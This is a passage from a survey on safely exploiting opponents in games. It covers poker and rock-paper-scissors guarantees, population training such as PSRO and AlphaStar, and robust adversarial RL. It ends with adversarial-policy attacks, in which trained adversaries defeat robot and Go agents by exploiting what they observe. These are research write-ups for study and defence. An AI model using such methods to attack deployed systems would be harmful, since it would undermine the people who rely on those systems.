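Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, notes that this is equivalent to playing a best response to the model from among the $\varepsilon$-safe strategies, for some $\varepsilon$. To see why, let $x^*$ be the solution and $v-\varepsilon$ its worst-case payoff. If another strategy guaranteed at least that much and earned more against the model, it would have a higher total in the formula, so $x^*$ would not be the solution.

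The equivalence does not specify which $\varepsilon$ corresponds to which $p$, and in rock-paper-scissors the relation has abrupt jumps. Below $p = 5/9$ the solution is uniform play. Between 5/9 and 5/6 it is one-third rock and two-thirds paper, with an exploitability of 1/3, and above 5/6 it is always paper. Poker has many more decisions, and the trade-off there can be very favourable. Against one Leduc opponent that called too often, Li and Huang found that a restricted response with $p=0.5$ and an exact model captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

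### Exploitation without risk

An allowance of $\varepsilon$ per round lets expected losses build up for as long as the match lasts. McCracken and Bowling also gave a version in which the allowance changes during play. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the allowance in this version as rising or falling by the difference between $v$ and the expected payoff of the player's strategy against the opponent's actual move. The allowance also rises by a small amount $f(t)$ in round $t$, for example $\beta/t$. With $\beta = 1$, these additions total about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The average payoff is guaranteed to reach $v$ only in an infinitely long match.

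Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm asked in 2015 when a player can exploit its opponent and still be sure of averaging $v$ in a finite match. Their answer depends on gifts, which are opponent strategies that are not best responses to at least one of the player's minimax strategies. A player using that minimax strategy against a gift expects more than $v$ without taking any risk, and it can stake the surplus later.

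Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since every strategy is a best response to uniform play. But suppose the opponent can also fumble, which loses it half a point whatever the player does. Each fumble adds 0.5 to the player's stock. After two fumbles the stock is 1, and the player can safely play paper for one round. If the opponent plays scissors, the stock falls to 0 and the player returns to uniform play. If the opponent plays rock, the stock grows to 2.

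The stock has to count expected payoffs and leave out luck. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that chooses uniformly at random and happens to beat rock wins a point, but its expected payoff was 0. Suppose it risks this point by playing paper in the next round. An opponent that knows the plan can reply with scissors, so the player loses a point in the second round whenever it wins the first, which happens one time in three. Its expected total over the two rounds is −1/3, below the game's value of 0.

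In each hand of poker, the player sees only part of the opponent's strategy, so the algorithms in Jeary and Turrini's paper assume that the opponent would have made the best possible decision at every point the hand did not reach. The player may miss some gifts this way, but it does not count any that the opponent never gave.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so programs solve a simplified version and translate the result back, which gives only an approximate equilibrium. A player that cannot guarantee $v$ to begin with cannot preserve it. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace $v$ with the worst-case payoff of the player's own starting strategy. A player can then benefit from gifts with any starting strategy, but the guarantee is only as good as that strategy.

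### A bounded total loss

A player willing to risk a small fixed sum over the whole match can exploit opponents that give no gifts. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and the value is 0. The algorithm's total expected loss stays below a constant however long the match lasts, and its winnings grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the opponent keeps to a flawed strategy.

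The algorithm mixes the minimax strategy with a regret minimiser, a learner that keeps its regret low. The learner's share starts very small. When its estimates show that the minimax strategy has done badly enough compared with some alternative, the algorithm doubles the learner's share and starts a new phase. With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the first phase can lose at most 1 compared with minimax play, and it ends only after a gain of at least 1. The second can lose at most 2 and ends only after a gain of at least 2, and so on. When phase $k$ begins, the player is therefore ahead by at least

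$$1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-2} = 2^{k-1}-1,$$

and it can lose at most $2^{k-1}$ in that phase, so its total loss is at most 1. These amounts are the algorithm's own estimates, which are correct on average, so the limit applies to the expected loss. In rock-paper-scissors, where payoffs range from −1 to 1, it comes to 2 points for the whole match.

The player sees only the result of the move it made, so it has to try a move to learn how good that move is. The method therefore needs a minimax strategy that plays every move with probability at least $\delta$. If the minimax strategy never plays certain moves, the player can run the method on the remaining ones, but it then gives up any profit that only the excluded moves would bring.

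The guaranteed profit can also take a long time to appear. The shortfall from the best fixed strategy grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}/\delta$ over $T$ rounds. With the constants in the proof, an expected profit against the 60/20/20 opponent is guaranteed only after about 300,000 rounds. The algorithm may well do better than its bound, but few opponents would keep the same habits for that long.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

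Li and Huang also use a per-hand allowance, but add a check that does not depend on the opponent model. Their method, CS-RNR, records how often the opponent takes each action in each of 12 kinds of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when its confidence interval, which is valid at every point in the match, lies clearly outside the range around equilibrium play. From the confirmed weaknesses it builds a cautious model and computes restricted responses at several values of $p$. Before playing any of them, it searches the whole game for the opponent strategy that would do the most damage. This search produces a certificate, which is the exploitability of the exact strategy the agent is about to play. The agent discards the strategy if the certificate exceeds the allowance, here 0.15 chips per hand.

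They tested the method in Leduc against 24 flawed opponents, playing ten 800-hand matches against each. The gains below are relative to the value of the game and averaged over the last fifth of each match.

| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half of the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
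| CS-RNR, budget 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium, until test hands confirm a profitable weakness | 0.034 | not certified |

The half-and-half mixture used the same opponent model as CS-RNR and earned about the same, but it was almost 14 times as exploitable as CS-RNR. As in the rock-paper-scissors example, a mixture takes on the best response's risk in proportion to the weight it gives that response. The fixed restricted response was nearly as good as CS-RNR and stayed within the budget, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will. In a comparison on six of the opponents, raising the fixed $p$ to 0.7 increased exploitability to 0.248.

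The most relevant test for drift used an opponent that showed an obvious weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response against the agent. CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand over the match, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Against an opponent that recomputed its best response whenever the agent changed strategy, the unbudgeted system lost 1.79 per hand. CS-RNR's worst single hand against that opponent had an expected loss of 0.063, the maximum its certificate allowed. Across three games and 36,000 hands against adaptive opponents, no expected loss exceeded its certificate by more than the numerical tolerance.

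A budget of 0.15 per hand would still permit an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. Losses in the tests were far smaller, partly because there was often little that CS-RNR could safely do. Some opponents deviated slightly at every decision but made no large mistakes. To confirm that such an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the method needs about 1,000 observations of that kind of situation, but 800 hands supply only tens. With a more sensitive detector, it began to exploit 1 of 12 such opponents in matches of 800 hands, 5 in matches of 2,400 hands and 7 in matches of 5,000 hands. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a best response. CS-RNR won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations in which they blundered came up too rarely.

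The choice of $p$ can also make CS-RNR miss a profitable strategy that is within the exploitability budget. CS-RNR tries $p = 0.5$ and then $p = 0.7$. In rock-paper-scissors against the 60/20/20 opponent, $p = 0.5$ gives uniform play, and $p = 0.7$ gives a strategy with an exploitability of 1/3, which is over the budget. CS-RNR would therefore stay with uniform play, although a direct search would find a strategy within the budget that earns 0.12 per round.

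### Learning about cards that the opponent folds

In poker, some weaknesses stay hidden however many hands the player observes, because an opponent that folds does not show its cards. Suppose two opponents are each equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand. One folds 60% of its weak hands and 20% of its strong ones, and the other does the reverse. Both fold 40% of the time, so they look identical to a player that sees only their actions. Using only the hands that reach a showdown, where players reveal their cards, does not solve the problem. If every call leads to a showdown, those hands contain no folds, and a player that estimates from them alone will conclude that neither opponent ever folds.

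In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, Guo (2026) has the agent steer some hands to a showdown. The agent can then estimate how many weak hands the opponent folded by subtracting the number shown from the number dealt. For example, if the opponent is dealt about 500 weak hands in 1,000 and 200 of them reach a showdown, the opponent folded about 300.

Steering a hand this way may lose the agent chips, so it chooses only probing strategies whose worst-case guarantee is at most an allowance $\rho$ below that of its starting strategy. The allowance limits how often a safe strategy can reach the situation the agent wants to learn about. If the starting strategy never reaches that situation and the allowance is small, halving the allowance doubles the number of hands the agent needs to learn the same thing.

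Guo tested the method on the last two betting rounds of a simplified hold'em game, with an allowance of 0.5 chips per hand. Against an opponent that folded too often in the final round, a million hands of ordinary observation gave a certified gain of 0.485 chips per hand. Using 800,000 of those hands for probing raised the certified gain to 0.692 and the actual gain from 0.688 to 0.810, close to the 0.828 that a safe player with perfect knowledge would have earned. In a separate test with an opponent whose public actions matched equilibrium play exactly, probing exposed the difference in all 30 runs and raised no false alarm in 30 control runs.

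Here "certified" refers to two guarantees. The certified gain is a lower bound that applies only if the opponent still plays as it did while the agent was collecting data. The floor holds for every opponent, including one that adapts. If the opponent in the first test changed its habits after the million hands, the agent could go from about 0.8 above its starting guarantee to up to 0.5 below it.

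An opponent's errors can also depend on what the agent does. Milec, Černý and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games*, study opponents that choose better actions more often than worse ones but still make mistakes, a common model of human play. An agent could seek a stable point where its strategy is the best response to the opponent's current mistakes. They prove that in some games this earns less than a minimax strategy would against the same opponent, even when the agent's model of the opponent is exactly right. This happens because the agent treats the mistakes as fixed, when a different strategy would lead the opponent to make larger ones.

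### Learned policies without a solvable game tree

A robot with continuous movements has no game tree that a program can search for the worst opponent. Researchers can instead train an adversary and measure how much damage it does. This is evidence about the worst case but not a guarantee, because a better adversary might do more damage.

In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) used two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant". Two agents share control of each robot's joints. One is rewarded for moving the body forward and the other for moving it backward. The first agent had ten episodes of experience with an unfamiliar opponent. It trained against a model that imitated this opponent but stayed close to a group of five opponents from earlier training. The model also kept learning to beat the agent. A second adversary, which the agent never trained against,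 learned to exploit each new version of it.

Shen and How scored adaptation and robustness on a scale set by two reference agents. The agent trained directly against the true opponent scored 1 for adaptation and 0 for robustness, and the agent trained only against the earlier group scored 0 and 1. The full method scored 0.50 for adaptation and 1.01 for robustness with the swimmer, and 0.60 and 0.79 with the ant. Without the link to the earlier group, adaptation was somewhat better, at 0.67 and 0.76, but robustness fell to −0.92 and −0.60. These negative scores mean that an agent trained against an imitation of its opponent was easier to exploit than one trained against the opponent itself. The favourable results may be somewhat optimistic, because Shen and How chose the method's settings using scores against the same two adversaries.

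Wu, Tang and colleagues, in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, consider an agent that has only recordings of its opponent. Their method, CSP (constrained self-play), trains the agent against an opponent model that must match the recordings where they exist and is free to do its worst everywhere else:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in C_D} J(\pi,\mu),$$

where $C_D$ is the set of opponent policies consistent with the data $D$ and $J$ is the agent's expected reward. In practice a penalty for departing from the recordings replaces the strict constraint.

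One example is a maze in which two players race to exits. The first to reach an exit gains the points marked there, and the other loses the same number. The agent can head for exits worth 1, 16 or 256. In one case, if the agent headed for the 16, the opponent would reach an exit worth 4 first, but the recordings only showed the agent heading for the 256 and the opponent heading for a 64. An agent trained against a simple imitation of the opponent concluded that the opponent always heads for the 64, so it headed for the 16 and lost 4 points. CSP took the exit worth 1. In another case, the recordings showed the opponent heading for the 64 even when the agent headed for the 16, and CSP took the 16.

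The same thing happened in larger tests. In a pursuit game with ten recorded episodes of poor quality, the escaping agent scored −16.7 with CSP and −29.8 after training against an imitation. Ordinary self-play scored −17.6, so training against the imitation was worse than ignoring the recordings. In a football exercise where the agent defended against a counterattack, CSP had an average win rate of 84% against five opponents, compared with 59% for imitation and 43% for self-play.

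These opponents did not change between the recordings and the test, so the results show protection against gaps in the data, not against drift. If the opponent in the second maze learned the reply that the opponent in the first one used, CSP's choice would lose 4 points, while the cautious exit would win 1. CSP also did better than restricted Nash responses in the pursuit game at every setting that Wu and colleagues tried. But a restricted response allows for changes in behaviour even in situations that the data cover, and a test with a fixed opponent does not measure that benefit.

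### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff in expectation, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee no longer holds when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves 90% of the time and has an expected payoff of −0.1, and they crash in 1% of encounters. If one driver starts going straight every time, the other's expected payoff falls to −1.9 and the crash rate rises to 10%. The driver who changed still has an expected payoff of −0.1, and so loses nothing by changing.

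In Chicken, always swerving has the highest guaranteed payoff, −1, but it gives the other driver a reason to go straight every time. How much a player gives up by playing safe varies from game to game. Ganzfried also gives a security game in which a guard chooses one of three targets to defend and an attacker chooses one to attack. The guard's equilibrium strategy has an expected payoff of −0.96, but if the attacker always chooses the first target, the guard gets −3.06 and the attacker does no worse than in equilibrium. The strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff gives the guard −0.96 against every attacker, so the guard gets this protection without giving up any of the equilibrium payoff.

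Ganzfried proposes a compromise, the safe equilibrium, in which the player assumes that the opponent tries to hurt the player with some probability and otherwise acts in its own interest. In Chicken, the player keeps to the Nash equilibrium strategy when that probability is below 10% and always swerves when it is higher. The player has to supply the probability, possibly with little evidence.

Additional opponents weaken the guarantee even when all the payoffs sum to zero. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three choose at random, each expects 0. If two of them secretly agree to show the same side, still chosen at random, the third differs from them half of the time and loses 1 point per round on average. No strategy can guarantee the third player a better average. Checking how often each opponent shows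 heads would not reveal the agreement, because both still do so half of the time.

Like a limit on regret, the worst-case guarantee applies to an average and covers only what the payoff measures. A designer could apply the same mathematics to harm by treating the opponent's payoff as the harm it causes and computing the worst case. But in many physical settings, that worst case is the same for every policy. For example, a forklift driver who wants to hit a warehouse robot can do so even if the robot never moves. In such settings, a useful limit on harm has to assume something about which co-players the policy will meet.

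## Training against a population of opponents, from simple games to StarCraft

Designers can make an assumption about future co-players concrete by collecting many opponents and training a policy against all of them, in the hope that it will perform well against any co-player that resembles one of them. Many of these methods began as attempts to fix problems with self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself.

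### Cycling and forgetting in self-play

Training an agent against its latest copy works well in games where a better policy beats every worse one. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking, so an agent that repeatedly learns the best response to its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, so the training record looks like steady progress even though the agent is repeating the same three strategies.

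A neural network can also forget how to beat a strategy once the copies it trains against stop using it, because training on new data overwrites what the network learned from old data. In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) tested for this in a simulated sumo match between two four-legged robots. They trained each agent only against its most recent version, then matched the final agent against copies saved during training. Several agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, lost to a significant portion of their past versions.

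A stronger PPO penalty on changes to the policy largely prevented forgetting, but it produced weaker fighters. Kaplanis and colleagues propose a method that links the policy to a chain of hidden networks, each changing more slowly than the one before, which pull the policy back towards its earlier behaviour. The final agents trained this way beat almost all their past versions, and by the end of training they were better on average than every PPO variant. Forgetting matters for drift because an opponent can return to an old strategy at any time, and a test against recent opponents would not reveal that the agent had forgotten how to beat it.

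### Agents that fit one another's habits

Two agents that learn together can also come to depend on each other's habits. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a statistic they call joint-policy correlation. They ran the same two-player training several times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. They then paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run, for 100 episodes per pair. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of players that trained together and $\bar O$ that of players from different runs, the proportional loss is

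$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

The main test was laser tag, in which each player sees only part of a map and earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam. On the smallest map, players that had trained together averaged 30.44 points, while players that had trained separately, with the same algorithm and under the same conditions, averaged 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On the largest map, the average fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%. The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-collecting game and 2.2% in a pathfinding game, presumably because the players had little need to coordinate.

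The scores add up both players' points, and a player who is tagged loses none. A lower score means fewer tags, so the mismatched pairs would be safer if being tagged were the harm. The experiment shows how much a policy can rely on accidents of its training. Training again from another seed and swapping the partners would be an easy way to check for this reliance in any system that learns with others.

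### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues propose a general remedy, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which builds a population one policy at a time:

1. Play the policies in the population against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy, and compute a mixture over the population, for example a Nash equilibrium of that small game.
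3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from the mixture. These opponents are fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary induced environment.
4. Add the new policy to the population, fill in the missing table entries and compute a new mixture. Stop when a new policy no longer gains anything.

Suppose the population for rock-paper-scissors contains only rock. The mixture is then all rock, and the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so once paper is added, the new mixture is all paper and the best response is scissors. Once the population contains all three strategies, the equilibrium mixture gives each a probability of one third. No response scores more than 0 on average against this mixture, so the algorithm stops.

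The exploitability of the mixture is 1 when the population has only rock, still 1 with rock and paper, and 0 with all three strategies. Adding paper doubles the population but gives no protection, because scissors is still missing. Lanctot and colleagues cite this game as a worst case, in which the algorithm has to find every strategy. They also cite evidence that equilibria in many larger games need only a small share of the possible strategies.

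The mixture determines which algorithm results. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the endless cycle described above. Equal weights on all past policies give a form of fictitious play, which avoids the cycle but can waste effort by adding a policy the population already contains. For instance, against an equal mix of rock and paper, paper earns 0.5 on average and scissors earns 0, so the next policy added is paper again. An equilibrium mixture can leave out some policies, so the learner gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy a minimum probability.

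For a complex game, reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response. In rock-paper-scissors, if the search had failed to discover scissors, the algorithm would have stopped at always playing paper. It would have appeared finished but been as exploitable as when it started. The search also requires a lot of play, which *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce.

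The laser-tag experiments used a faster, parallel version of PSRO with a fixed number of levels, each trained to respond to those below it. With ten levels, the loss from playing with a stranger fell from 34.2% to 5.5% on the smallest map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, the loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

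This generality can reduce reward. In the pathfinding game, where there was almost no mismatch to repair, players that trained together scored 108.73 with ordinary training and 90.15 with the population method, about 17% less.

Training against a population of opponents doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. In Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version earned more against a set of fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past strategies. But neural fictitious self-play became less exploitable later in training. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their methods may give up some closeness to equilibrium in exchange for the ability to adapt to many kinds of opponent.

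### AlphaStar's league

The largest worked example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies and see only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe many cycles among the game's strategies, like those in rock-paper-scissors. Good counter-strategies are also hard to find by trial and error. For example, an agent that fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries air units, because it has not yet learned to use them.

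Every agent therefore began by imitating human games, and a penalty kept its later play close to what it had learned from them. Reinforcement learning then took place in a league with three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** are the ones that the league exists to produce. They train against themselves and against saved players from the whole league.
- **Main exploiters** train against the main agents to find their weaknesses. After adding a copy to the league, they return to the policy learned from human games and start again.
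- **League exploiters** train against all saved players to find strategies that nobody in the league can beat. After saving a copy, they have a 25% chance of starting again.

A main agent spends 35% of its games in self-play and 50% against past players of every kind. The remaining 15% go to past main agents that it can no longer beat and to past main exploiters. Within each group of past players, the agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ with probability proportional to

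$$\big(1-\Pr[A \text{ beats } B]\big)^p,$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 95% of the time and one exploiter 10% of the time. Its average win rate is 94%, which looks excellent. If it chose opponents uniformly, only 1% of its games would be against the exploiter, but with $p = 2$ the share is 77%. The rule moves training away from the best average result and towards the best worst case.

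Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in a smaller setting, with one map and one of the game's three races. They rated agents on a scale where a bot that never acts has 0 and the built-in "Elite" bot has 603. Pure self-play reached 1519, almost the same as the 1540 for an equal mix of self-play and games against difficult past players. But a single rating hides differences in the lowest win rate against any past version. Averaged over training, this was only 46% for self-play and around 70% for the methods that used past opponents.

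Training only against past players, without self-play, produced less forgetful agents but much lower ratings: 1143 with uniform sampling and 1273 with more games against difficult opponents. Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. Human games had an even larger effect. Agents trained without them reached only 149, below the built-in "Very Easy" bot at 418. Much of the league's variety therefore came from the human games its agents had imitated, and strategies that no human had used were harder for it to find.

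In the full run, twelve agents trained for 44 days and created almost 900 saved players. Some sets of three players formed rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that Vinyals and colleagues had kept out of the league, which is better evidence of protection against new opponents than results inside the league.

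The AlphaStar league was less varied than its number of players suggests. *Navigating the landscape of multiplayer games* analysed 888 of the players and found several groups whose members performed alike. Three of the groups consisted of weak agents from early in training, and another consisted mainly of specialised exploiters. Few other teams could run a league on this scale. *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to follow the design with one main agent and four exploiters, but it generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30.

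AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. It played under anonymous accounts against opponents the online system selected, and Vinyals and colleagues stopped one round of evaluation early because players had worked out who they were facing. They state that these conditions do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar in repeated play. The ranking shows skill against a varied human population that had little chance to adapt. In the league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. But each exploiter had limited time to find a weakness, and someone with more time might find one it missed.

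### Adversaries inside the simulator

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning puts the opponent into the simulator itself. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots trained in simulation to cope with differences in friction or mass. They treated such differences as extra forces and trained an adversary to apply the most damaging ones, for example by pushing on the foot of a hopping robot. The robot's policy $\mu$ and the adversary's policy $\nu$ share one objective:

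$$\max_\mu \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\nu}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t, b_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the robot's action, $b_t$ is the adversary's force and $r$ is the robot's reward. Training alternates: the robot learns for a while against a fixed adversary, and then the adversary learns against a fixed robot.

The designer has to decide how strong the adversary may be. Pinto and colleagues note that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task. A limit that is only somewhat too high can make the policy too cautious. In the warehouse, suppose the adversary may make forklifts fail to stop on at most 0.3% of crossings. Crossing at full speed then scores at least 60 points per shift, against 50 for waiting, so full speed is the max-min choice. If the limit is 0.4%, the score for full speed can fall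 to 49, so the robot waits at every crossing. When the real forklifts always stop, raising the limit from 0.3% to 0.4% halves the robot's reward.

The objective carries that risk, but it doesn't always appear in practice. In four simulated tasks, with 50 training runs each, the robots that Pinto and colleagues trained against an adversary received higher average reward than conventionally trained ones, even when tested without disturbances.

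The max-min objective can also permit too much harm, because the reward it protects is an average. With the 10-point collision penalty from the earlier warehouse example and a failure limit of 1%, the max-min choice is still full speed, despite the frequent crashes. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) says the method's known weaknesses include the lack of any explicit treatment of risk and unstable training even in simple control problems. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the max-min solution is usually hard to find with neural networks, so a designer who uses this objective may not get a policy that achieves it.

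A policy can also overfit to its adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) tested this by swapping adversaries between training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues swapped partners. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other seeds, while those trained against three generally withstood all of them.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tests a similar defence against opponents trained specifically to beat a finished policy. Earlier defences had protected the policy from one such adversary but left it vulnerable to new ones, a pattern that recurs in Go. In two simple environments, new attackers needed more training to exploit a policy that had trained against a larger population, but the defence did not rule out a successful attack.

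### Diverse partners and rational adversaries

Variety in a population helps only if it gives the learner a reason to behave differently with different co-players. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) trained co-players that ranged from competitive to generous in how they weighted their own reward against others' reward. It then trained a selfish agent as a best response to the whole group. In games like the Stag Hunt and Chicken, the agent learned to adapt to its co-player and did better with co-players it had not trained with. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned one fixed policy and did poorly with unfamiliar co-players.

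A likely reason is that defection scores highest against any co-player that does not retaliate, so an agent trained in a population with too few retaliators learns to defect every time. The test co-players included tit-for-tat and a player that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the game. Constant defection does badly against both.

Adding adversaries to a cooperative game creates another difficulty. A partner whose only aim is to lower the team's score can simply refuse to work, and no policy does well with such a partner. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage and rule it out with a constraint. The adversary may lower its partner's reward, but its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the partner might have used:

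$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}) \text{ for some } \pi'_{-i}.$$

Here $O_i$ is the adversarial aim, $\mathrm{BR}$ is the set of best responses and $\pi'_{-i}$ is a possible policy for the other players.

Suppose a robot and a forklift meet in an aisle. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they choose differently. The forklift can also block the aisle, which scores −1. An unrestricted adversary always blocks, so the robot learns nothing useful from it. Blocking is never a best response, so a rational adversary has to choose left or right. A robot that chooses between the two sides with equal probability then averages 0.5 against any rational forklift. Lauffer and colleagues explain the idea with a small game that has the same worst-case values.

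To enforce the constraint, they give each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to cooperate with its manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its own behaviour so that the adversary picks up habits that clash with the victim's. After training, the manipulators are no longer needed.

In one layout of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, an agent trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a rational adversary. The agent had learned a routine in which both cooks move clockwise around the kitchen. The adversary moved anticlockwise, which is just as sensible, and the two blocked each other. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that a capable policy can fail even when its co-player's behaviour is neither hostile nor foolish.

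The rationality constraint also changes how to interpret earlier measures of diversity. A common method trains agents to score well with their own partner and badly with everyone else, on the theory that low scores between groups indicate different strategies. In this kitchen, agents trained that way scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others, but they got the low score by standing in front of the plate dispenser when paired with a stranger. With the constraint, the score with others rose to 240, which suggests that the low score had come from sabotage rather than different strategies. Lauffer and colleagues mention two other 2025 projects that encountered the same problem. One mixed situations from games with familiar and unfamiliar partners, and the other limited the adversary to partners that a generative model could produce.

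The choice of attack also affects what a test can find. In a game where two players score by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other, Lauffer and colleagues attacked each trained agent in two ways. In one attack, they searched for a rational partner with whom the agent scored badly. In the other, they searched for a partner with whom the agent scored badly but a different agent scored well.

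| Training method | Reward in training | Attack on the score | Attack on the gap to another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Diverse population, rational | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Adversary that lowers the score, rational | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Adversary that widens the gap, rational | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

A tester who used only the attack on the score would have ranked self-play tied for first. The other attack shows that neither self-play nor the diverse population offered much protection in this game, but training against a rational adversary did.

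Every agent in the experiment, including the most robust, scored 0 against an unrestricted adversary that collected no coins. The rationality constraint is therefore an assumption about which co-players the policy will meet. It covers a forklift driver who follows a different convention, but not one whose brakes have failed or one who wants to cause a collision. It also assumes that the partner's goal is known. A driver paid per delivery may have good reason to block an aisle, even if that is irrational under the simulator's reward.

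## Superhuman Go programs beaten by newly trained adversaries

An adversarial policy is a trained adaptive adversary. It only has to find actions to which its target responds badly, so it does not have to be good at the task itself. Researchers first trained adversarial policies against simulated robots and then against Go programs that can beat the best human players.

### Winning by falling over

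In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play to wrestle, take penalty kicks and block a runner. They froze the policy under attack, called the victim, which turned each game into an ordinary single-agent problem for the adversary. They then trained the adversary with a standard learning algorithm, rewarding it for winning. The adversary encountered the victim's actions during play but had no access to the inside of its network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as the victims.

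In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over although the two never touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by fixing the blocker's observed position at a typical starting value. Unable to see its opponent, the runner lost 78% of games to the normal blocker but won 99% against the adversary, so the adversary had been winning only by affecting what the runner saw. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to cause the collapse.

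The attack did not always work so well. In humanoid sumo, where a wrestler loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. It did even worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's input in humanoid sumo, but only 15 in the four-legged version.

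Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against a normal blocker. Training it against both kinds of blocker reduced the forgetting, though the normal blocker still won 57% of games. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on each retrained runner, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign of partial progress, because the runner no longer collapsed just from seeing its opponent.

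### Training an adversary against KataGo

Those robots were not especially skilled, so their weakness might have come from poor play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023).

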